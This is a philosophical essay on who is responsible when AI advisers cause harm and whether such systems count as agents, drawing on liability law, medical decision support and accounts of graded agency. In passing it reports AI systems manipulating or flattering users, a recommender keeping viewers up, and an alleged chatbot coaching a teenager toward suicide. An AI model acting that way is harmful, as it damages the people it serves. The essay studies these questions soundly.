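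The view is most awkward for the video recommender. If Crook is right that people rarely notice anything agent-like about recommenders, it would not count as an agent, even when it learns which videos keep a viewer watching past her bedtime. There would be more reason to call the collision warning an agent whenever a driver credits it with saving his life, although it never adapts to what drivers do. Someone who wants "agent" to mean a system that pursues goals through other people can't let users decide which systems count.

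## Who is responsible when AI advice causes harm?

Experiments can show whom people blame for a harm, but not whom they ought to blame. To work that out, philosophers usually apply two conditions that go back to Aristotle. A person is morally responsible for what she does only if she controls it and knows what she is doing. A driver who has a seizure at the wheel fails the control condition. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because a factory mislabelled the bottle fails the knowledge condition. If the label had been correct and she hadn't read it, her ignorance would be her own fault and wouldn't excuse her.

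Control takes more than moving one's own body. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) summarises an influential account of control that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave in 1998. On this account, people control what they do when they grasp the relevant reasons for acting one way or another. That presumably requires them to keep track of their situation and work out the likely results of each option.

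### The adviser, the developer and the user

The collision warning and a rule-based treatment recommender clearly fail both conditions. The recommender can't decline to rank the treatments, and nothing in it represents the fact that a patient might die.

A chatbot is a harder case. If it reliably changes its advice for good reasons but not under mere pressure, it has something like control in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, and it can explain why careless medical advice is wrong. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI system can be morally responsible, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and language models only mimic rational thought. Much of this argument depends on the premise that the models aren't conscious, which is hard to prove. Whether a chatbot can assume responsibility is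 easier to assess. A doctor who has harmed a patient can face the family and change how she works. A chatbot can apologize, but this usually doesn't change the advice it gives the next patient.

Developers meet the conditions for being responsible for some things but not others. They choose the training data and decide how to test the program and when to release it. They may know that it errs in 4% of cases, but they don't know about this patient. So they can be responsible for releasing a program with a weakness they knew about or should have looked for, even though nobody at the company chose surgery for him.

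The doctor knows the patient and makes the choice, which makes her the obvious candidate.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Makers and operators are normally held responsible for what their machines do because they can predict and control them. If a machine keeps changing its behaviour as it learns, they may be unable to predict what it will do, so blaming them seems unfair. The machine can't take the blame either. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) describe the gap more generally as a point in the progress of automation at which no agent has enough control to take responsibility or be held responsible.

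This responsibility gap seems to close when a system only gives advice. The treatment recommender may be as unpredictable as Matthias's machines, but it can't operate on anyone. A doctor has to read the ranking and agree to it, and she can refuse. However the program reached its recommendation, the person who makes the final decision has reasons for it and knows what surgery is.

### A doctor who gives way

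Suppose the doctor favours radiotherapy for the patient with the tumour because he seems frail. The program ranks surgery first, and she can't follow how it reached that ranking. She has disagreed with it 60 times in two years, and as far as she could tell, it was right every time. She books the operation, and he has a disabling stroke during it.

She controlled the decision and knew the risks, so she is responsible in the sense that she has to answer for it. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether deferring to the program was reasonable. The program's perfect record is weaker evidence than it looks. A program that was wrong in 5% of such disagreements would still have nearly a 5% chance of being right in 60 out of 60. She also rarely finds out what the other treatment would have done. When a patient recovers from surgery, she counts the program as right, though radiotherapy might have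 worked equally well.

An AI system's advice can be "right" in a weaker sense than a doctor assumes. Bleher and Braun discuss a proposed "digital tumor board" for breast cancer, which scores surgery, radiation and systemic therapy for each patient. Its designers trained it on doctors' past decisions, and each score is the probability that doctors would choose that treatment. A high score for surgery therefore shows that doctors have tended to operate on similar patients, which is good evidence for surgery only if those doctors chose well. The system also lists similar past cases, which a doctor can check.

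Still, a program that is wrong one time in twenty may well be more accurate than the surgeon's own judgement. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who insist on the authority of clinical judgement, accept that a doctor fails professionally if she declines without justification to use a tool that demonstrably reduces error. If the program was the better judge of cases like this one, she may have made the right choice and been unlucky, since surgery sometimes goes wrong even when everyone has chosen well.

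Who is responsible depends on why she disagreed with the program. Perhaps she had watched the patient struggle to climb onto the examination couch, and the program's records didn't mention it. Its 60 successes would then give her little reason to trust it here, because it hadn't taken into account what she saw. She would be at fault for setting that aside without asking anyone.

Or perhaps the program did take frailty into account, but was trained on data from a hospital whose surgeons operated on frail patients only if their hearts were unusually strong. Its excellent record there would mislead everyone about this man. The doctor could hardly have discovered this. The developer could have, by testing the program on patients from other hospitals, and the doctor's hospital could have asked whether anyone had done so.

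The managers might also have made it harder for doctors to depart from the ranking, by requiring them to defend each departure in writing and scoring them on how often they departed. The doctor would still decide, but the managers' policy would lead her to follow the ranking nearly every time. The managers would deserve a good part of the blame if the policy discouraged her from acting on what she had seen.

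### When a person decides in name only

Critics of the idea that a human decision closes the responsibility gap point out that a person can formally make a decision while exercising little judgment. The system's opacity, the person's habit of accepting its advice, and the loss of the skills needed to assess that advice can each contribute.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how decision support affects users' domain-specific autonomy, their capacity to govern their own actions within an area of skill, such as diagnosis. Using any tool skilfully includes noticing when it has stopped working. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong. Radiologists learn to pause an MRI scan when a patient fails to hold his breath, because they know the image will be inaccurate. An AI system usually gives no comparable sign. It becomes less reliable when a case differs from its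 training data, but users often can't tell when this is happening, and its stated confidence may be high even when its answer is wildly wrong. Without warnings, users can't judge when to rely on the system and when to question it.

In the example, the doctor's only warning was her own disagreement with the program, and a doctor who habitually defers will ignore that warning. When doctor and program agree, there may be no warning. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who estimated that doctors wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistake in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the doctor and the AI are. Explaining the AI's output didn't meaningfully reduce the problem.

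Relying on AI can also erode people's skills. Buijsman and colleagues collect findings from several professions. Financial professionals who came to rely on AI reported knowing less about their customers and about how to do tasks unaided. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Doctors became less confident in their own diagnoses. In a separate experiment, students gave better feedback on each other's work with AI prompts, then did significantly worse when the researchers took the prompts away. Some of this evidence is weak, because the financial professionals were describing themselves, lower confidence doesn't always mean lower ability, and the student experiment shows dependence on help rather than a skill decaying over years. But most of the findings are consistent with skills fading, and a doctor who can no longer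 assess a tumour independently can't check the ranking.

Buijsman and colleagues add that a person's values may shift without her noticing. If a program ranks treatments by expected survival, a doctor who uses it daily may gradually stop asking patients what else they care about, without ever deciding that survival matters most. Buijsman and colleagues worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values than about some losses of skill. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided, for example, may be better off if she produces better code with an assistant.

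In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina considers the problem from the decision-maker's position. She describes AI as an "epistemic plug" that supplies a belief the decision-maker would otherwise have had to form herself. In her example, you must decide whether to take an unseen animal home to your children, and your only information is an image classifier's estimate of how likely it is that the animal is a dog. The classifier has a high success rate, but every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to identify wolves by the snow. It could therefore classify a wolf photographed on grass as a dog, and you could take the wolf home.

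Babushkina thinks philosophers have focused too much on whom to blame afterwards. Someone who consults a classifier before adopting an animal can be fully prepared to take the blame for adopting a wolf and still do nothing to avoid it. Responsibility *in* deciding, as opposed to responsibility *for* the decision, requires that person to evaluate the output as a reason before acting on it. This includes asking what gives the classifier its authority. The doctor would likewise ask which facts about the patient the program used and whether anyone had tested it on similar patients. Neither needs to understand the program's inner workings to ask these questions.

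On this view, opacity and habit don't usually excuse the user. Babushkina says that relying on AI is nothing like having a gun to one's head. The user remains free and can seek information, so unless somebody deceived or forced her, she may be to blame for letting her own judgement decay. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but he could have controlled how much he drank.

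That argument is persuasive for an experienced doctor who stopped thinking because it was easier, but less so for a junior doctor whose hospital has had her use the program since her first week. She can't have neglected a skill she never had, and she didn't design her training. A doctor with ten minutes per patient also can't investigate how a company validated its software. So the duty to find out whether the program can be trusted falls mainly on the hospital that bought it, which has the time and bargaining power to question the company.

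### Too many candidates

In most versions of the treatment case, somebody is responsible, but it is hard to work out who. Bleher and Braun think this is typical. They argue that AI advice leads to diffusion of responsibility, in which several people could answer for a harm but nobody has settled which of them should.

Medicine already divided responsibility for harm among several people before AI. In a German hospital, Bleher and Braun explain, the head physician is legally responsible for a department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient can sue the attending doctor personally for malpractice. All of them may have to answer for the same bad outcome. Dividing responsibility leaves a real gap only when people manage it badly, with each assuming that someone else will check the output. The sensible response is to decide who checks what before anyone uses the system.

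Daniel Tigard, whom Bleher and Braun discuss, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He argues that people are used to assigning responsibility in complicated cases, and that they hold pet owners responsible for damage the owners couldn't foresee or directly control. The comparison works well for compensation but less well for blame, because a woman who pays for the vase her cat broke may have done nothing wrong. Society can always decide who pays without settling whether anyone deserves blame.

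### How the law finds someone to answer

Courts and legislatures can use this difference. They have to decide who pays or who must seek approval, and they can do so without deciding whether an AI adviser acts.

The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the site said that the policy didn't cover trips already taken, and the airline refused a refund. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to its decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including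 a chatbot. The tribunal said that this argument in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

The tribunal called Air Canada's argument a remarkable submission and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. The tribunal thus treated the chatbot's statements as the airline's own, much as Butlin and Viebahn's idea of proxy assertion would. The outcome did not depend on whether the chatbot was an agent. Companies are ordinarily responsible for what their human staff tell customers too, so the airline's argument would have been just as odd if Moffatt had been talking to an employee.

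California has ruled out a related defence by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Civil Code defines artificial intelligence partly as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so under the law AI systems can be autonomous, at least in the operational sense, but their autonomy is not a defence. The law does not class them as products or speakers.

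AB 316 still lets defendants present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and the fault of other people. The developer of the treatment recommender can therefore blame the doctor, though not the program. The developer may also be able to use a version of Matthias's argument, that nobody could have predicted what the program would recommend.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its new Product Liability Directive, goes further for the products it covers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. If a product's whole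 purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so, which would apply to a collision warning that fails to sound. If a defect is excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex, the court must presume it once the injured person has shown that it is likely, though the manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption.

Under the directive, if a defective recommender and a doctor's mistake together injure a patient, the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. But a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A patient whose doctor carelessly followed bad AI advice may therefore receive more compensation than someone who carelessly followed a chatbot's bad advice themselves.

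Both would first have to show that the defect caused the harm. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) points out that EU law doesn't settle when a product that only prompted a human decision counts as the cause of harm, so each member state applies its own rules. The directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt.

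Advice is also difficult to treat as a product because the directive's preamble excludes information. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute proposes a way to distinguish information from products, using the example of a horseradish poultice that should stay on the skin for eight minutes. If a platform merely displays someone's post that says eight hours by mistake, the post is information, as it would be in a book. If an AI system composes a recipe that says eight hours, its own functioning has caused the injury and its maker can be liable. The same holds if faulty training makes the system pick the one mistaken post from many correct ones. Under this proposal, chatbots count as products when they generate advice, and a video recommender's choices can create liability even though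 other people made the videos. These suggestions are tentative, and the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

The same program can have two legal descriptions. In another of the institute's examples, a hospital uses an AI system that wrongly classifies a patient's tissue as free of cancer. The system is a product in a claim against the developer, while interpreting its output is part of a medical service in a claim against the hospital.

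American regulators classify medical advisory software by its inputs and its users. The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, explains when decision-support software counts as a medical device and so needs oversight. It doesn't cover who pays for harm. Software that analyses scans is a device, but a program that uses the radiologist's written report to give doctors a ranked list of recommendations can fall outside the definition if they can review the basis for the list. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for every such program.

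The guidance addresses the worry about empty decisions by describing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which it says grows when time is short. Software for urgent decisions therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, since a doctor is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA has become more permissive in another respect. Exempt software could previously offer only a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency now won't enforce its device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, which leaves the doctor to think of the alternatives herself. This applies if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

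Plaintiffs in American lawsuits over chatbots and social media mostly argue that the system is a badly designed product. The European Law Institute cites *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide. In another case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for defective or negligent design and for failing to warn users. Federal law gives platforms immunity for content that other people post, but courts disagree about whether this protects the algorithms that select and arrange those posts. Some judges reason that selecting and arranging posts is the platform's own speech, which the immunity doesn't cover. Under that reasoning, the same algorithm can be treated as both a defective product and the platform's speech in different parts of one case.

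### Agents that nobody should blame

Something can be an agent without being morally responsible for what it does. A toddler who pulls a cat's tail, for example, is acting but isn't to blame. Her parents may scold her so that she learns, but they would be wrong to resent her as they would an adult who did the same.

The comparison with a child supports calling an AI adviser an agent only if the adviser lacks responsibility for a similar reason. The child has plenty of wants but little grasp of moral reasons. A chatbot can state moral reasons fluently, but it may not want anything. If it can't be responsible because blame is pointless for something without wants, then it lacks what Davidson's account requires for action, and the child's example doesn't show that it is an agent. If it has simple wants but can't grasp why harming a patient matters, or can't change its priorities after doing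 so, it resembles the child and can still be an agent.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues exclude AI systems from responsibility mainly because they lack consciousness. Whether this also means they aren't agents depends on whether beliefs and desires require consciousness, and Powers thinks they don't.

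## Can agency come in degrees or kinds?

A toddler can act before anyone can fairly blame her, which suggests that the abilities of an adult agent don't all develop at the same time. Some philosophers conclude that a machine could have part of what makes a person an agent. Agency might come in degrees or in kinds, or it might be a set of separate abilities that a system can have in any combination. Longin calls proposals like these middle-ground accounts. To improve on the minimal conditions, such an account should distinguish the four advisers from one another, and where it places each of them should have consequences.

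### Agency at a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, replaced mental states with three criteria for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A system meets or fails these criteria only at a level of abstraction, which is a chosen set of observable features. Longin illustrates the idea with a chess program:

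| Level | What the observer sees | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program's instructions and stored values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single game | The moves of one game | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tournament | The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The program is an agent only at the tournament level. Nobody can see it learn during one game, but over a tournament it may stop falling for a trap that beat it in the first round, so its rules seem to have changed. Someone reading the code sees that a fixed instruction produced the change by updating some stored numbers. Longin concludes that such systems lack autonomy or interactivity at the code level, but by his own analysis they lack adaptability.

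It is odd to say that a program stops being an agent once someone reads its code, since the code only reveals how the program adapts. By the same reasoning, people would not be agents either. When a human player learns from a defeat, connections between her neurons change, and to a neuroscientist who knew the laws behind those changes, her learning would look like a fixed rule updating stored values.

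Floridi and Sanders can accept this, because on their method whether something is an agent can only be settled relative to a level of abstraction. The worry is that anyone can then get the answer she wants by choosing a suitable level. They address this charge of relativism in a companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004). The best defence is that some levels suit a given purpose better than others. An opponent preparing for the next round needs the tournament level, while an engineer looking for a bug needs the level of the code.

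Suppose a hospital has two programs that recommend treatments. The developers froze one before release and retrain the other every Sunday night on the latest cases. At the level of a single consultation, the two look identical. Each takes in a record, returns a ranking and does nothing until the next record arrives, so each is interactive but neither autonomous nor adaptable. At the level of a year's rankings, the frozen program is unchanged, but the retrained one may rank surgery first for a patient in March and radiotherapy first for a nearly identical patient in June. No patient's record prompted the change, so at this level the retrained program is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

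If the level of abstraction also includes the engineers who choose the new data and approve each version, the result changes again, because the engineers are then the ones changing the program's rules. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses levels of abstraction to ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Weekly retraining gives little reason to think a program has become that autonomous, since people chose the schedule, the data and the tests that a new version must pass.

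The three criteria separate the four advisers, but in an unexpected order. A video recommender that learns from each day's clicks easily meets them at the level of a month. A collision warning with a fixed threshold isn't adaptable at any level. The chatbot starts using plainer words when a user asks it to, but the change usually ends with the conversation, and it does nothing until somebody types. So the recommender and an email program's spam filter are both clearer agents than the chatbot.

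Even a river may meet Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for agency. It responds to rain, shifts its sandbanks in dry weather, and changes how it will respond to the next storm by cutting a new channel. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that Floridi and Sanders leave out goal-directedness and adds it as a fourth condition, which would exclude the river but not the spam filter.

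Being an agent in this sense implies little. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on what an observer can see. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for the treatment recommender is never to rank first a drug the patient is allergic to, one violation makes the program evil. That is a strong word for an error that may come from missing a line in the patient's record, and it doesn't imply that anyone should blame the program, since Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility.

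### Agency without intelligence

Floridi (2023) extended this approach to chatbots in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, writing that "we have liberated agency from intelligence." A wave on the sea affects the world but can't learn to do so better, whereas ChatGPT can because its developers trained it with reinforcement learning. Floridi thinks ChatGPT does this without understanding anything.

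Floridi holds that this agency differs in kind from human agency. In a review of his later book *La differenza fondamentale*, Montanucci (2026) reports that AI systems meet the three criteria for agency but lack intentionality, consciousness and the capacity to determine their own purposes. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that Floridi now calls this new type "Artificial Agency" and distinguishes it from human intention, biological purposefulness and mechanical determinism.

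In *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, the sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023) objected to the claim about learning. He argued that ChatGPT doesn't improve in a self-directed way, because firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct the process. As with the retrained recommender, but on a larger scale, whether the model adapts or the company adapts it depends on whether the chosen level includes the company. The woman with chest tightness sees only the replies, so it is natural for her to leave the company out. That would be a poor choice for a regulator who wants to know why a new version has started flattering its users.

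Floridi's claim that language models lack intelligence is no more secure. Striano notes in *Can artificial agents act?* that whether intelligence is just solving problems or also takes understanding probably depends on how one defines it. Van Lier reverses Floridi's position, denying that language models lack intelligence but doubting that they are agents. Part of Floridi's evidence was that ChatGPT couldn't name the only daughter of Laura's mother. Models now solve far harder problems, so if intelligence means solving problems, Floridi's claim is false. If it means understanding, the claim conflicts with the evidence that language models represent some of what their text describes.

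Floridi's category doesn't distinguish the chatbot from the video recommender, since both act successfully and improve through training. It is still a useful reminder that if a system can succeed without understanding, a fluent answer about chest tightness isn't enough to show that the chatbot understood the question.

### A ladder of abilities

Another approach is to rank systems by what they can do. The lowest level in the ranking Longin describes is a simple robot imagined by the philosopher Philip Pettit. The robot moves around a room looking for objects of a particular shape, puts any it finds into a bucket, and keeps moving if it finds none. It responds to its surroundings as it pursues this goal, but it can do nothing else.

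The next level is the principled agent, which pursues its goals under rules that permit some means and forbid others. The socially aware agent also takes account of other people and their norms, as a driver does when she gives way to children. Longin puts smart thermostats on the lowest level, and self-driving cars and robots that can run obstacle courses above them. He thinks even a car with built-in moral rules would not be socially aware, because applying a stored rule isn't the same as weighing a particular situation.

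The middle rung combines two abilities, restraint and versatility, but a system can have one without the other. The rung's definition concerns restraint, while Longin's examples show versatility. A robot can climb obstacles of any size without exercising restraint. A treatment recommender with fixed rules may have restraint without versatility. It never suggests a drug that the patient is allergic to, but it can't handle a condition that its guidelines don't mention. A video recommender trained only on viewing time can adjust to almost any viewer, but it lacks restraint because it rejects nothing that keeps her watching.

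The collision warning doesn't reach even the lowest rung, because it tries nothing else if the driver fails to hear the chime. The chatbot is hard to place. Suppose the woman with chest tightness mentions that she is alone and frightened, and the chatbot explains the risk more gently. This looks like social awareness, but the chatbot may only be writing as a sensitive person would. The same question arose about whether it cares for her. The chatbot also waits for somebody to type, whereas Pettit's robot goes looking for its objects. A system can therefore show signs of the highest ability while lacking something that the simplest agent has, which makes it doubtful that the abilities form a ladder.

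### Stages of responsibility

In 2006 Peter Asaro proposed a continuum from amoral machines to fully autonomous moral agents. As Longin reports it, robots are already causal agents, because they have effects, but they aren't moral agents, because nobody holds them morally responsible. Children fall in between, and the law treats them accordingly.

Longin considers a continuum of agency the most promising middle-ground proposal, but he objects that the law doesn't use one. If agency were continuous, every small gain in ability would bring a small gain in agency. German law instead has a few stages. Longin cites the threshold for criminal liability at 14, partial responsibility from 14 to 17, and full adult responsibility from 18. A child's legal position therefore changes on her fourteenth birthday, even though she is no more capable than she was the day before. The stages are less rigid in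 practice, because German courts also consider a young defendant's maturity and can apply juvenile law to some people aged 18 to 20.

Stages work for children because most of them develop in a similar order and at a similar pace, which makes age a rough but convenient test of maturity. AI advisers don't develop this way. A collision warning system doesn't become a more advanced kind of adviser as it ages, and a higher version number doesn't show that a program has a better grasp of right and wrong.

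In Asaro's proposal, a system's position on the continuum does have a consequence, since it concerns how far people can hold the system responsible. But the four advisers all seem to belong at or near the amoral end, and we would have to establish that the chatbot can be responsible for something before moving it up. Longin accepts a further limit, which is that a law can tell courts how to deal with agents without explaining what an agent is.

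### Longin's scale

In his 2020 paper, Longin proposed his own gradual account, a scale of separate steps with the minimal account at the bottom, the human-like account at the top, and other sets of criteria between them. He mentions animal agency as a possible middle step, but the only one he develops is based on the minimal theory of mind, which the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly set out in 2013.

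Their theory helps to explain how young children and apes can do well on some tests about false beliefs without having an adult's concept of belief. In such a test, a child might watch a puppet put chocolate in a drawer and leave, after which somebody moves the chocolate to a cupboard. The question is where the puppet will look. As Longin presents the theory, a system can predict the answer by doing four things:

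1. It works out the puppet's goal from its movements.
2. It keeps track of which objects the puppet has encountered.
3. It registers where the puppet encountered the chocolate.
4. It expects the puppet to act as if the chocolate were still there.

Longin denies that ordinary AI systems reach the middle step, because programs with fixed rules carry out a task somebody else set, such as issuing recommendations, and learning systems only extrapolate patterns from data. He thinks future systems that combine both designs might qualify. On this scale, ordinary advisory systems share the bottom step with the thermostat, although Longin added the middle step to capture differences between AI systems.

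His reasons for excluding them are weak, because none of the four abilities depends on who set the task. A collision warning could have a second camera that follows the driver's eyes. It would infer from her indicator that she means to turn left, and detect that she hasn't looked at the cyclist beside her. It would then predict that she will turn as if the road were clear, and chime. If she had already seen the cyclist, it would stay silent. This system comes close to having all four abilities, which makes it a better adviser, since advice is most useful when it covers what the other person has missed. But it still wouldn't want anything, and it would be strange to rank it above a chatbot that can discuss a diagnosis.

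Longin's dissertation appears inconsistent about how far gradual accounts of agency succeed. Its summary describes AI advisers as "something in between that only a gradual notion of agency can capture". Its second chapter reviews Floridi and Sanders's method, the ladder, Asaro's proposal and an account of groups as agents, and concludes that none is fully adequate for distinguishing AI systems from tools. Both can be true if Longin means that the right account will be gradual but nobody has found it yet. Longin would then need to argue for "only", because the failure of several middle-ground accounts doesn't show that a better one must succeed. It could equally be evidence that agency has no single scale.

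### Profiles instead of a total

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, drops the single scale and describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks or maintains certain states in many situations, so that Dennett's intentional stance helps to predict or explain its behaviour.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity and, at higher levels, relies on what it has learned more than on what its designers built in.
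- Efficacy: it affects the world without anyone else's help.
- Planning: it has learned to do things because they make something else possible later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, which on Dung's proposal it does if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them.

None of these requires consciousness by definition, though Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency require it in fact. Goal-directedness is the most basic, because a system without it isn't an agent. A pocket calculator isn't goal-directed, since saying that it wants to get the sum right doesn't help anyone predict the result.

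System A has more agency than system B only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher on at least one dimension, neither has more agency overall, because there is no total score.

Dung doesn't discuss the four advisers as a group, but the definitions suggest roughly these profiles:

| Adviser | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
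|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | None | None | None | None | None |
| Treatment recommender with fixed rules | None | None | None | None | None |
| Video recommender that learns to maximise long-term viewing, with autoplay | Minimal | Some | Low | Minimal | None |
| Chatbot adviser | Minimal | None | None | Some | Unclear |

The first two systems resemble the calculator. The collision warning starts its own activity, but this doesn't count towards agency because the system has no goal. The video recommender learns to give up some viewing today for more tomorrow, which is a minimal form of planning. It also starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. The chatbot has no autonomy because, as Dung says of ChatGPT, it acts only when it receives a prompt. But it can work through a problem in several steps, and it may have something like beliefs. The recommender is ahead of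 the chatbot on some dimensions and behind it on others, so it makes no sense to ask which is more of an agent overall.

Profiles also help when two products use the same language model. The version that books a clinic's appointments has more efficacy than the version that only answers questions, and more autonomy too if it checks for cancellations without a prompt. Both versions have the same ability to reflect on their reasons. The clinic therefore needs new limits on what the system can do, but has no new reason to trust its judgement.

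Efficacy is the weak point of Dung's account when applied to advice. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information for a person to act on, which is nearly the definition of an adviser. The simulated chatbot that learned to get people to smoke by encouraging them would score zero. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but remain agents in other respects. Yet such a person can dictate a letter that ends a friendship, and the score would reflect that someone else wrote it down but not the effect it had. For advisers, it would be more useful to measure how reliably their output changes what people do.

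In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that make up a system's profile: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These capacities support one another. A system that represents its options and expects certain results can learn when the results turn out differently. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust ranks low on this profile, as does a sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people keep its limits in mind.

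Unlike Dung, they describe agents that affect the world only by communicating with people. One of their examples is a pair of smart glasses that guides the wearer through a task. The wearer does the physical work, while the system monitors what happens and adapts its next instruction. By contrast, they say, people don't usually consider image classifiers to be agents, because classifiers only predict and categorise.

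This suggests separating advisers by whether they adjust to the results of their advice. A treatment recommender that ranks options and gets no information about the patient's outcome resembles a classifier, while one that tracks the patient's recovery and revises its advice resembles the glasses. The chatbot can also adjust within a conversation if the woman reports back, and the video recommender does so with every click. Whoever deploys an adviser that adjusts in this way has to check how its success is measured, since the same feedback can train it to help people or to manipulate them.

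The lists of dimensions differ, sometimes only in how they group the same features. Dung counts learning as part of autonomy, while Chai and Railton list it separately, but on both lists a frozen program would have a lower profile than one that keeps learning. Other differences matter more. Dung includes direct effects on the world, and Crook's profile of video recommenders includes having a body, so an adviser scores low on features that have little to do with how well it advises. Dung treats usefulness as a reason to accept the five dimensions and leaves open whether they also capture what agency is. If usefulness is the test, people with different purposes can reasonably use different lists.

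For some purposes, the important facts lie outside the system. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, expect the ethically significant effects of AI to come from how it changes existing social relations, for example when it serves as a companion or helps care for elderly people. If the woman with chest tightness starts telling her worries to the chatbot instead of her sister, the nurse, the sisters may grow apart, whether or not the chatbot has beliefs or plans ahead.

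*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) goes further by dividing agency into intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation, and locating each in the human, the AI or both. In the conversation about chest tightness, the woman brought a vague worry and an objection, and the chatbot brought advice and reasons. By the time she called a taxi, she had a definite plan that neither side's contribution fully explains.

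## Does agency belong to the human and the adviser together?

Even if neither the woman nor the chatbot fully explains the plan she ends up with, it doesn't follow that the two together are an agent. A tennis rally depends on both players, and one player's shots can't explain it, but we can explain it without treating the pair as a third agent. Philosophers have offered better reasons for looking beyond the individual. A person and a machine might form a group that acts, or they might act jointly without forming one. The machine might become part of the person, or delegation might spread a single action over several parties.

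### A doctor and a program as a group

Companies, courts and states seem to do things that none of their members does alone. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, treats such organisations as agents in their own right. On the account he developed with Philip Pettit, an agent needs three things:

- states that represent how things are, like beliefs
- states that represent how it would like things to be, like desires
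- the capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of these states

This resembles Davidson's pattern of belief and desire, but List thinks that living tissue, electronics and social organisation can all support such states.

List's evidence for group agents comes from how social scientists explain behaviour. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by its pursuit of profit, and political scientists model the Cold War as a game between two states. List argues that if we can't explain what a group does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. Cooperation alone isn't enough, because workers on strike act together but the agents are still the individual workers.

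A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. Suppose two doctors and a treatment recommender sit on a tumour board, which backs surgery only if the tumour is operable, the patient is strong enough and radiotherapy is unlikely to work. The board takes a majority vote on each condition:

| | Operable | Strong enough | Radiotherapy unlikely to work | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
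| First doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second doctor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Program | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The board recommends surgery even though each member's own answers count against it. To explain why, we have to mention the board's procedure as well as its members' opinions.

A doctor who consults the recommender alone has no such procedure. She reads the ranking and decides. The pair's verdict is hers if she uses her own judgement and the program's if she always defers. Either way, her beliefs, her aims and the program's output explain why the patient had surgery, and treating the pair as a further agent would add nothing to the explanation. By List's test, then, the doctor is a user and the recommender is her tool. List also says that AI systems with limited capacities and little autonomy may be best viewed as advanced tools.

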